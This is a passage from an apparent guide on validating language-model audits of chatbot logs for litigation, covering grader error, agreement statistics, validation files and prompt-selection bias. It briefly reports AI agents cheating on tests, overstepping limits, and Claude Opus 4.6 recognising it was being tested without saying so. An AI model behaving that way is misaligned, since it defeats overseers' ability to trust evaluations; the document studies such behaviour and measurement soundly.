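Comparisons are more prone to error than single counts. The attorney general might allege that breaches became more common after an update, using one set of error rates to correct the counts for both versions of the chatbot. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests this kind of shared correction. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions with known answers, and a third, Mistral Large, graded them. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the uncorrected grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers, and the shared correction magnified the resulting gap in scores.

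Fiedler suggests checking sensitivity + specificity − 1, a measure called Youden's J, before trusting any correction. A low value is a good warning sign, but a high value isn't enough to justify trusting the correction when breaches are rare. The dosing model's J is 0.89, and a model with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity would have the same J but produce 99,500 false alarms. Fiedler's reporting advice is more useful to a court: a report should state whether and how the count was corrected, give sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, explain which sources of uncertainty the final interval covers, and make a weaker claim if the checks go badly.

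### A real count: sexualized images made by Grok

A widely reported estimate from January 2026 is a good test of these methods, although it concerns images instead of conversations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok, an xAI chatbot that can post images on the social network X, produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days. The group, which campaigns against online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a total of 4.6 million. An AI tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as photorealistic sexualized images of people, and the group applied that share to the total.

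Sampling error is a minor concern. With 20,000 randomly chosen images, it adds or subtracts only about 30,000 from the estimate.

The tool's errors matter more. The group reports the tool's accuracy as an F1 score of 95%. F1 combines precision and recall, and equals 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives). The same score can result from mostly false positives or mostly false negatives. An F1 of 95% would mean that about 2.7 million images were sexualized if all the errors were false positives, and about 3.3 million if they were all false negatives. Either way, the claim that Grok made millions of these images still holds, provided that the score applies to images like those in the sample.

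The same score would be much less reassuring for a rare event, because F1 depends on the base rate. The dosing model would have an F1 of about 94% on a test set of 1,000 breaches and 1,000 harmless conversations, but about 46% on the real logs. *A Home for Hate*, a report on antisemitism on social media, says that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled 679,584 posts as antisemitic with an F1 of 0.85, and warns that some of those labels are wrong. If that score holds for the posts the model searched, the true number of antisemitic posts among them could be from about 500,000 to 920,000. If the score came from a test set with a much larger share of antisemitic posts, the true number could be far lower.

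The Center for Countering Digital Hate used a different method for its rarer category, sexualized images of likely children. An AI-assisted process flagged images, and reviewers then checked manually that the person was clearly under 18. This found 101 images, 0.5% of the sample, which the Center scaled up to about 23,000. At this base rate, the same as in the dosing case, unchecked flags could have been mostly false alarms, so manual review was the right response. Sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. If the reviewers judged ages correctly, the estimate is probably low, because it leaves out any images that the AI-assisted process missed.

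The definition may affect the main count more than the tool's errors do. The group counted anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing as sexualized, which could include an ordinary beach photograph. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women. The newspaper made that estimate by running two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January and checking a selection by hand, according to The New York Times' *Musk's AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. The three projects used different categories and samples, so their figures can't show which is most accurate. But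 all three found that such images were very common, and that agreement is better evidence than any one F1 score.

In court, the group's estimate would be fairly good support for a claim that Grok made more than 2.5 million images meeting the group's definition, but poor support for a claim that it made three million images without the consent of the people in them. The group didn't analyze the prompts or the original pictures, and it says its findings don't measure consent.

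## Judging whether the method was validated for this use

Every error rate in the dosing case depends on people reading some of the conversations and deciding which ones breached the policy. A validation study organizes that reading so that someone else can check it. Under the draft note to Rule 707, judges should look for validation in similar circumstances, but the note gives no method for carrying it out. The closest thing to a manual is *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, by Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), who include staff of the British and American government institutes for testing AI. They write that the field still has no standard approach, so the company can't defeat the count of breaches merely by showing that the state departed from their guide.

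### Designing the test

The study needs a written definition of a breach before labeling begins. The definition should include examples of what counts and what doesn't, such as whether repeating the dose printed on the packet is a breach. Language models apply these definitions literally, according to Transluce, which makes the transcript-analysis tool Docent. Human readers tend to fill gaps with their own judgment. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) reports that a human reader and a language model agreed on only seven of ten records for one rule. The researchers concluded that the reader had misunderstood the rule, and that an unstated threshold of seriousness would change what they were measuring. They may be right, but an opponent should look closely at any study in which the people testing a model decide that the human reader was wrong.

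The records used to validate the method should be a random sample of the logs in dispute, or separate random samples of the flagged and unflagged conversations, not examples someone picked as instructive. Meridian Labs' *Validation*, the instructions for the log-analysis tool Inspect Scout, tells developers to look through their transcripts and choose good examples, and describes the resulting score as a "rough heuristic" for judging changes to a prompt. This is a sensible way to develop a prompt, but hand-picked examples are probably clearer than average, so an expert who presented that score to a judge as the error rate would be misusing it.

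At least two trained people should label each record without seeing the model's answer or knowing which result would help the side that hired them. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers recorded whether they agreed with a language model's classifications. This is a weaker check than classifying the incidents independently, because a reader who sees a plausible answer may accept it.

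Blind labels can also lose their value if researchers later revise them selectively. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), researchers labeled 138 AI answers to programming requests without seeing the model's labels, then re-examined every answer on which they and the model disagreed. Many of their corrections may have been right. But reviewing only the disagreements can never lower the agreement score, and it won't reveal answers that both the researchers and the model got wrong. A fairer review would also check a random sample of the agreements.

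A test overstates accuracy if the prompt's author has already used the same records to improve the prompt. The usual precaution is to divide the labeled conversations in two, revise the prompt on one set, and run the final version on the other, called the held-out set. This step is easy to skip. In their worked example, a prompt for detecting AI agents that refuse a task, Dubois and colleagues reviewed the results on their validation set, rewrote one of the definitions, and tested the new version on the same set. That is harmless in a tutorial, but a second score obtained this way would be poor evidence in court. The research organization RAND found that automatic methods of improving prompts often fitted the peculiarities of their validation data. The company should therefore ask how many versions of the dosing prompt the state tried, and on which conversations.

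The study should also report results by language, length and type of record. In *Hippo* (2026), a language model judged whether web-browsing agents had succeeded genuinely or by luck. It agreed with human readers on 94.3% of the runs, but on only 84.6% of those involving a map website, which accounted for six of its 11 errors. Small groups need separate samples. If 5% of the dosing conversations are in Spanish, a random sample of 1,000 will include only about 50 of them, and 45 correct labels out of 50 would be compatible with a true accuracy from 79% to 96%.

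### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each gave their usual mix of answers:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a person and a language model each judged the user's side of 100 test conversations.

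| | Model: pass | Model: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: pass | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Person: fail | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

They agreed on 77 conversations. By chance, both would pass 71.1% of them (0.90 × 0.79) and both would fail 2.1% (0.10 × 0.21), for an expected agreement of 73.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.77 − 0.732) / (1 − 0.732), or 0.14. The model caught only four of the ten failures. When a model judged the agents' side, where failures were common, it agreed with the human majority on 86 of 100 runs, for a kappa of 0.71.

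Kappa depends on how common breaches are, so a party can raise it by choosing the test set. The dosing model, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would have a kappa of 0.89 on a test set in which half the conversations were breaches, and 0.46 on the real logs. By a common convention, 0.89 is "almost perfect" agreement and 0.46 is "moderate". The expert should produce the underlying table of results as well as the kappa.

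Agreement between the human readers also matters, because the reference labels depend on their judgment. Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, warns that "gold" labels contain errors that common measures of quality can miss. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached a kappa of only 0.398 on whether AI agents had grounded what they told each other. If the state's readers agreed as little about the dosing policy, the company could argue that the policy was too vague to count as the promise the state claims it was. The attorney general's best response might be to count only replies that every reader called a breach.

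Researchers also have to decide what to do with hard cases, and their choice can improve the score. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) counted ambiguous cases as agreeing with the model and reported a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. *Hippo* left out six of 200 runs because its readers disagreed or couldn't decide. Six runs are too few to matter much, but if a third of the dosing conversations were ambiguous, counting them as agreement or leaving them out could make a poor method look good.

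### Results for labeling transcripts

The table gives recent tests in which people checked a language model's labels, newest first.

| Study | What the model judged | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, November 2026 | Whether an agent overstepped in specific ways | Ten records per rule, with a blind reader | Agreement on 7 of 10 for one rule |
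| *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, October 2026 | Whether coding agents stayed within limits | 200 runs, three readers | Strong on three simple checks, weak on following instructions |
| *Hippo*, October 2026 | Whether an agent's success was genuine | 200 runs, two readers | 94.3% agreement, kappa 0.89 |
| *Refusing the Impossible*, September 2026 | Whether an answer invented code that doesn't exist | 138 answers | 94% agreement, kappa 0.91, after review of disagreements |
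| *EUDAIMONIA*, May 2026 | Whether an AI's reply broke a given rule | 90 replies, six readers | 86.7% agreement, kappa 0.71 |
| Dubois and colleagues, April 2026 | Whether an agent refused its task | 400 records, labeled by a researcher | F1 of 0.998 |

In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), the language models struggled with instructions because they had to track everything an agent did across a long log and decide whether its actions together did what the user had asked. A breach that develops over 80 messages could cause the same problem in the dosing case.

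The task in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) is the closest to checking a chatbot's reply against a policy. The human readers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76, and the model agreed with them at 0.71. This is fairly good evidence that a language model can do this kind of work about as consistently as a person.

*Overeagerness* describes its check as a way to detect serious errors and warns that ten samples can't tightly bound the error rate across all records. Even ten correct answers out of ten would be compatible with an error rate of about 26%.

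These studies reasonably support a finding that a particular conversation broke a policy, which a judge can also check by reading the conversation. They give much less support to a count of such conversations. *Hippo*, for instance, drew half of its sample from runs the model had flagged, whereas only about 1.4% of the dosing conversations carry a flag. Fine distinctions are also less reliable than broad ones. In *Refusing the Impossible*, when the researchers and the model both thought an answer contained invented code, they agreed on the type of behavior only 67% of the time.

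A party may instead rely on a tool's reputation. Docent, Inspect Scout and Anthropic's Petri all use language models to label transcripts, and Anthropic has used Petri to help assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model stages simulated conversations and another scores them, and Anthropic describes the scores as a way to find the most concerning transcripts for people to review. A Petri score is therefore no evidence of how often something happens to real users. Transluce offers Docent for measuring how common a behavior is, but the user still has to define the behavior, and a good result with one definition is weak evidence that the tool will work well with another.

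The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses three language models to look for cheating by AI systems in its tests, and reports cases where the models' average confidence is at least 5 out of 10. Its description of the method, *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), also contains no error rate.

### Results for finding the cause

Claims about cause have much weaker support. Researchers usually test them by giving a language model the log of a task that an AI agent failed and asking which step went wrong. Most of these tests include only failures, so they don't measure how often the model would find fault with a successful run. The scores also depend on what counts as correct. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) distinguishes step accuracy, which means naming the right step, from agent accuracy,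 which means naming the right one of several cooperating agents. Agent accuracy is easier to achieve because one agent may take many steps. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a more lenient score that accepts an answer within a few steps of the right one.

The log may not contain the information needed to locate the fault. For *Fine-MFA* (November 2026), two people independently labeled 270 failed runs, and the researchers classed 145 as needing images as well as text for this task. Leaving out text can be just as damaging. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reports gains of up to 76.5% when the model could see what the agents had been told as well as what they wrote.

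Often no single step causes an AI agent's failure. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failures by AI agents serving simulated airline and retail customers, and found a first action that made success impossible in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had given up, and the "correct" answer was by convention the point where it gave up, near the end of the log. A rule that always named the last step, regardless of what the log contained, was right 67% to 96% of the time on the sets of failures they examined. An expert who reports 70% accuracy at finding the faulty step should therefore have to say how accurate that rule would have been on the same failures.

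### Why a benchmark score does not carry over

A benchmark is a public set of test records with known answers. The surest way to know the cause of a failure is to create it, and the benchmark Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures created this way. *ReCast* (2026) describes the procedure, in which the developers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed.

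Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that the inserted errors could be detected without understanding why they were errors. In one part of the benchmark, consisting of 311 text-game runs, a simple program that compared words within each step separately found every error. Three general-purpose language models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3) found only 56% to 59%. Xu and Gao also trained two smaller models on the benchmark's answers, and both scored nearly 100%. When ordinary reasoning was added after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while those of the general-purpose models they retested fell by at most nine.

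A party could truthfully tell a judge that one of those trained models was almost perfect on a public benchmark, even though the model had mainly learned where the agent's reasoning stopped and would probably be close to useless on a company's own logs. The general-purpose models' lower scores are more trustworthy, but those models still missed more than 40% of the errors. Newer models may do better, which is a reason to test the model the party actually used.

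An overall score can also mislead when a benchmark mixes natural failures with other kinds. On another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based program each found 50.3% of the failures. On the failures that had arisen naturally, GPT-4.1 found 54.5% and the program 20.0%. A company's logs contain natural failures, so the second comparison is more relevant to them than the tied overall score.

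Performance seems to have improved since *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced a benchmark of failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. Naagarajan and Streif give its step accuracies as 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two parts. The method in *TRAJDEBUG* (August 2026) found the critical error in 41.8% of 869 runs, although these were different records. *CatchBench* (August 2026) could not clearly separate the leading model from seven others on a test of 126 failures, so a claim to have used the best model would be hard to prove.

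Two other benchmarks from 2025 focus more on describing failures than explaining them. *TRAIL* (2025) tests whether a model can find and categorize the errors in a log, and has 841 labeled errors in 148 logs, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). MAST sorts failures into 14 types. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) gives a kappa of 0.88 for MAST, but this measures agreement among expert annotators, and a party should not quote it as a language model's accuracy. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that when language models assigned failure types to whole logs, the results were too unreliable to use, especially for the finer categories. These studies are relevant to audit findings that count failures by type, and the most recent is discouraging.

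The step-finding studies support, at most, a claim that a particular step made the software fail, not that the failure injured anyone.

### Who ran the test

When a tool's maker or a litigant runs the validation study, they choose the definition, the sample, the readers and the treatment of hard cases, and they usually know which choices would help them. Their study therefore deserves less weight, even if nobody was dishonest. Makers can also claim more than their evidence supports. MIT says its AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to classify incident reports, agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. But MIT's *How is AI harming us?* acknowledges that a systematic validation study has not yet been completed, and the pilot study MIT published in June 2026 covered ten incidents.

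SimpleAudit's *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework* offers another way to validate a tool when no labeled data exist. SimpleAudit's maker tested whether its tool and Petri could each separate safe AI systems from unsafe ones and give similar scores on repeated runs, and both tools passed. These checks are useful, but a model that made the same mistake every time could pass the second one, and neither produces an error rate for individual labels.

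Outside researchers rarely have access to the company's logs, so the only test on the right records may be the one the attorney general commissioned. It would be a mistake to prefer an independent benchmark on the wrong records. The attorney general can make the commissioned study more credible by fixing the protocol before seeing any results, hiring readers who don't know which side is paying, and giving the company the labeled conversations so its own readers can check them.

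### Incident reports

A finding that incident reports show a pattern depends on whether the model sorted the reports correctly and whether the reports represent what happened. Validation can only establish whether the model sorted them correctly.

There is little evidence on how well language models classify incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) used three language models to classify 6,639 incidents by vote. The researchers warn that their measurements are weaker for the kinds of harm that appear mainly in 342 reports written like news stories. Those reports most resemble what a court would see in a consumer case.

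MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the pilot study, in which two expert reviewers and eight language models classified the same ten incidents in five ways. On three of the five, several models matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement with each other. That was easy to do for severity of harm, because the reviewers' agreement was only 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. MIT also compared the models with the consensus that the reviewers reached after discussion, which probably favored the models, because a consensus is less erratic than one reviewer's first answers. On the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, four of the eight models did worse than chance. MIT then tried six revised prompts on the same ten incidents, and with one of them its best model matched the reviewers on all five classifications. It plans to use held-out incidents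 in future.

*The Quiet Path* used a larger sample of 100 workplace incidents. The model's kappa against the two researchers' consensus was 0.76, which is respectable but below the reference level they had set. They took one more step to finalize the prompt before applying it to all the incidents. Good results on aviation or medical-device reports would be only weak evidence that a method works on AI incident records, because people usually file those reports through established schemes, whereas most AI incident records are news articles.

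Even perfect sorting can't make the reports representative. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database: someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and report it, and the database must pick up the report and accept it as within scope. Dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers are likely to pass all six stages, but slow or diffuse harms usually don't.

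Their case study on chatbots and self-harm shows why a count must also be compared with how much people use the product. They estimate that conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But conversations in which users sought support on these subjects rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with such responses fell from roughly 60% to 33%. These rough figures extend OpenAI's data to other companies' chatbots, and under the researchers' model, the probability that the rate fell while use grew is only 58.6%. Even so, a state that relied only on the rising count could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether the product had become more dangerous.

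Duplicate entries are a further problem. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that collects incidents from news coverage and uses OpenAI models to classify them. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* warns that an article appearing more than four days after an event is likely to become a separate entry. It gives no error rate for the classification, and the OECD does not verify the articles. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for chatbot self-harm cases in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, three individual cases remained.

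General stories can also distort the number of victims. In another database, a language model counted between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm in 12 matching entries. Almost all came from two entries, one of which was based on OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. A company that publishes such figures could look far worse in an incident count than one that doesn't.

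Definitions of an incident also differ. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, while some databases include near misses. Nobody has settled whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many. Company monitoring is also incomplete. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

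Many reports are also second-hand. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) represents each of its 9,705 entries by a single media article, and cautions that a company's reported response may be only an announcement. A model can accurately extract "the company fixed the fault" from an article even if the company never fixed it.

Once duplicates are removed, incident reports can support a claim that at least a certain number of people alleged a certain kind of harm. That may be enough to show that a company had notice of a problem, or that an investigator should obtain the logs. The reports can't support a claim that 2% of users were harmed, or that one chatbot is more dangerous than another.

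### The least a validation file should contain

Two readers could each label 1,000 dosing conversations in about 17 hours, at one minute per conversation. Compared with the cost of a lawsuit this is cheap, and it leaves the attorney general with little excuse for not having a file. It should contain at least:

- **The definition of a breach**, with examples, borderline cases and the date of every change.
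- **The prompt, the exact model version and the settings**, which should be the same in the test and in the full audit. Dubois and colleagues advise repeating the validation whenever the model changes.
- **The source of the test records**: which logs they came from, how the statistician drew the sample, and which records anyone excluded and why.
- **The readers' original labels**, before any discussion or correction, with their qualifications, their instructions and what they could see.
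- **Agreement between the readers**, including the number of cases they found ambiguous and how the study counted them.
- **The full table of right and wrong labels**, overall and by language, length and type of record, so that the company can calculate sensitivity, specificity and their intervals for itself.
- **A record of every test**, showing which conversations the state used to write the prompt, which it held out, and how many times it ran the model on the held-out set.
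- **The names of whoever designed, conducted and paid for the study.**
- **For incident reports, the rules for collecting them and removing duplicates**, and the source of any figure for how many people used the product.

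## Checking for failure modes that an average error rate hides

Two auditing models can both catch 90% of the breaches in the dosing logs and leave 99% of the other conversations unflagged, even if one spreads its mistakes across every kind of conversation and the other makes most of them in long conversations or in replies about one drug. The second model could badly distort a comparison between two drugs or two versions of the chatbot, and its average error rates would not reveal the problem.

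An opponent who finds such a problem has to connect it to Rule 702. The useful conditions are (b) sufficient facts or data, (c) reliable methods, and (d) reliable application to the case.

### Invented details and guesses

A language model can produce a quotation that appears nowhere in the log, or a dose that nobody mentioned. A short program can easily catch invented quotations by searching the log for the exact words. An expert should run that search on every quotation taken from an auditing model. If the expert repeats an invented one, the judge has a clear reason under condition (b) to exclude whatever depends on it, much as in *EcoFactor*, where the licenses contradicted the expert's claim.

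Guesses are harder to detect. Suppose the dosing policy sets different limits for adults and children, and a user asks how much of a drug to give "her". If the conversation doesn't give her age, the right label may be "cannot tell". A prompt that allows only "breach" and "no breach" forces the model to guess, and some models guess even when the prompt allows "cannot tell".

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this tendency with factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The October figures below come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

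| Model | Month (2026) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

Each rate is a share of the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% of the questions right, so a rate of 11% on the other 42% means that it answered about 5% of the whole test wrongly. A model that knows more may still guess when it doesn't know the answer. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy of any model on this test and the highest hallucination rate in the table. The rates can also change with each version. After a week, OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Sol, which had a rate of 60%, with GPT-6.1 Sol, which had a rate of 54%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*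 (2026).

These figures are a good reason to demand a direct test, though they come from a different task and so aren't error rates for the dosing count. The state could take conversations that its readers agree don't settle the question, mix them with ordinary ones, and count how often the model answers "can't tell." It could also delete the decisive message from conversations with known labels and see whether the model's confidence drops. If it doesn't, and the logs contain many incomplete conversations, the company can argue under condition (b) that the labels on those conversations lack a sufficient factual basis. If the prompt gave the model no option to decline, condition (c) is the better argument, because the method itself produced the guesses.

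### Answers that change with the wording

An auditor can write a prompt asking whether a reply breached the policy or whether it complied, and can list either answer first. A reliable method should give the reply the same label regardless of the wording or the order of the answers.

Artificial Analysis (2026) tests this with 120 questions and 440 variations on them, made by reordering the options, swapping their labels or negating yes/no questions. Its results are for decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and give each a probability. These models are tempting for a large audit because they are cheap. Those tested cost between $14 and $859 per million tasks, while a small general-purpose model, Claude Haiku 5.5, cost $6,240 at its highest setting. Their consistency varied enormously:

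| Decision model | Questions on which the answer stayed the same |
|---|---|
| Mammoth 27B | 99% |
| Drex Max v1.1 | 91% |
| GLiDE v1.2 | 88% |
| Clef | 67% |

A model can be consistent without being accurate. Mammoth 27B did well on consistency largely because it kept giving "don't know" answers, and a model that labeled every conversation "no breach" would be perfectly consistent.

The probability can move even when the answer doesn't. Artificial Analysis scores a question as zero if the preferred answer changes between versions. Otherwise the score is one minus the range of this quantity across the versions:

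probability above chance = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Here p is the probability of the preferred answer and K is the number of options. Suppose a model puts the probability of a breach at 95% under one wording and 70% under another. With two options, the probability above chance falls from 0.9 to 0.4, so the score is only 0.5 even though the label is "breach" under both wordings. The difference matters whenever a count depends on a threshold, as the count of flagged messages (377, 181 or 23) did in the Raine case. An expert who counted only conversations with a breach probability above 90% would include this one under the first wording and leave it out under the second.

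For the dosing case, the statistician could write ten versions of the prompt that a pharmacist would consider equivalent, run them all on the same conversations, and report the range of counts. A jury can use a range of 4,000 to 6,000. If the range is 900 to 14,000, the company has a strong argument under condition (c) that the method measures the prompt's wording more than the chatbot's behavior. The versions have to be equivalent. If one treats the dose printed on the packet as a breach and another doesn't, they define a breach differently, and a reliable model should produce different counts.

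### Details missed in long records

A user might mention in message 12 of a conversation that the patient is six years old, and the chatbot might recommend an adult dose in message 90. An auditing model that misses the age will label the recommendation as permitted.

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so some tools summarize a long record in stages. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can drop details, such as why an attempted fix failed. With GPT-6 Astra, it introduced a different approach in its coding tool, Codex, where the model keeps notes and can search the earlier text. This should help, but the model will find the child's age only if it searches for it.

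A newer model may omit more facts than an older one. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor on one part of a coding benchmark. Artificial Analysis found it more likely to leave out key facts on that part.

Small error rates also add up when a label depends on several details. In another test by Artificial Analysis, models answered 15 questions about each of 1,500 documents, such as receipts and research papers. Drex Max v1.1 got 97% of the answers right, but it got all 15 right for only 63% of the documents. Independent mistakes would produce about the same result, since 0.97 multiplied by itself 15 times is about 0.63. Claude Haiku 5.5 got 99% of the answers right, and all 15 right for 92% of the documents. A dosing label may depend on the patient's age and weight, the strength of the tablets and what the patient has already taken, so a high score for extracting single facts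 would overstate the model's accuracy on the label.

The direct test is to place a decisive detail near the beginning, middle or end of conversations of different lengths and measure sensitivity at each position. The message containing the detail has to look natural. Otherwise the model may flag it because it looks inserted rather than because of its content, as happened with the inserted errors in the Who&When Pro benchmark.

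Condition (d) fits this failure best, because a method that works on short conversations may not apply reliably to long ones. If the state tested the model only on conversations of up to 20 messages, the judge could limit the expert's testimony to conversations of that length instead of excluding the whole count.

### Models that judge their own family

A chatbot company that wants to audit its product cheaply will probably use its own language model. Models from one developer often share a design and training data, and several studies have found that some models favor output from their own family.

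A model's bias toward answers from its own model family is hard to measure, because the model may rate those answers highly for being better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research showing that simple comparisons can mix up bias and quality.

*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, is the closest of these studies to an audit. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judged whether AI responses were unacceptable. Across 7,489 of these decisions, the judges were modestly less likely to call a response from their own model family unacceptable, even after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses were unacceptable in general.

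An opponent can't just assert that a company's model is lenient toward the company's chatbot, because this bias varies by model family. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT models gave higher scores to their own families, but Llama and Mistral models did not. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how often a judge preferred its own family's output with how often judges from other families preferred the same output. By this measure, Gemma favored its family by 3.8 points and Llama by 2.6, while Qwen was 2.8 points harsher on its own.

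A bias of a few percentage points could reverse a comparison between two chatbots with similar records, though it wouldn't erase a finding of thousands of breaches. To test for it, an expert could have models from at least two other developers label the same replies, then check each model's labels against those of human readers. The human labels are essential because a disagreement between two models doesn't show which one is wrong. If the company's model misses more breaches by the company's own chatbot than by others, condition (c) is the natural ground for challenging its low count.

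### Trying several prompts and keeping one

An analyst who tries ten prompts gets ten counts and can report only the most convenient one. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much this freedom matters. They ran 18 language models on 37 labeling tasks from social science, with five to seven prompts per task. They used the 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They treated the conclusions drawn from human labels as the correct ones.

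| Result according to the human labels | What at least one combination of model and prompt could do | Share of hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference | Produce a significant difference | 94.4% |
| Significant difference | Hide the difference | 98.1% |
| Significant difference | Produce a significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

Defendants can take advantage of this as easily as plaintiffs can. If the attorney general claims that breaches became more common after an update, the company's expert could search for a prompt that makes the increase disappear, and would probably find one.

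Honest analysts can also reach wrong conclusions. With a reasonable model and prompt picked at random, the conclusion was wrong about 31% of the time for the most capable models and 50% for the smallest. These figures average the rate of false discoveries with the rate of missed or reversed ones. The choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk, while the type of task explained 21%. Careful prompt writing therefore offers little protection on average, although someone who sees the results first can exploit small differences between prompts. High agreement among the human readers did not predict a lower risk.

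The study used older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and newer ones may do better. It also tested comparative hypotheses, and errors were most common when results were close to the threshold of statistical significance. A claim that the chatbot breached its policy thousands of times is less vulnerable to such errors than a claim that the rate rose from 0.50% to 0.53%.

Human labels are the best defense against false discoveries. The false discovery rate was around 10% when researchers used only 100 human labels and no model, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections also reduced false discoveries, but they raised the share of real differences that the analysis missed by up to 60 percentage points.

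Baumann and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably detect selective prompting from the published result. They recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. The company should ask the statistician for the same information, including any trial runs on the disputed logs, and should rerun the analysis with the discarded prompts. If the statistician tried 12 reasonable prompts and concealed the 11 that gave lower counts, the judge could find under condition (d) that the opinion doesn't reflect a reliable application of the method.

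The study is also useful against a party that relies on general acceptance. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on labeling text with language models and found that 85 recommended the practice, but 48 of those 85 disregarded validation, the step that would show whether the technique worked.

### Why a model's reasons may not explain its label

An auditing model can attach a sentence to each label, such as "The reply breached the policy because it gave more than the daily maximum." A reader can check this sentence against the conversation, but it may not describe what produced the label. If the model gives the label first, the reason comes too late to influence it. If the model writes the reason first, the reason can influence the label, but so can things it doesn't mention, such as the order of the options or the presence of a milligram figure. A court deciding whether to trust 14,450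 flags needs to know what the labels depend on, and an explanation attached to one label doesn't establish that.

Researchers can now partly check for information that a model represents internally but leaves out of its output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two language models together. The first describes a third model's internal activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. When Anthropic used this tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it found cases where the descriptions indicated that Claude recognized it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods. In court,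 such a description would be a second piece of AI output that needs validation.

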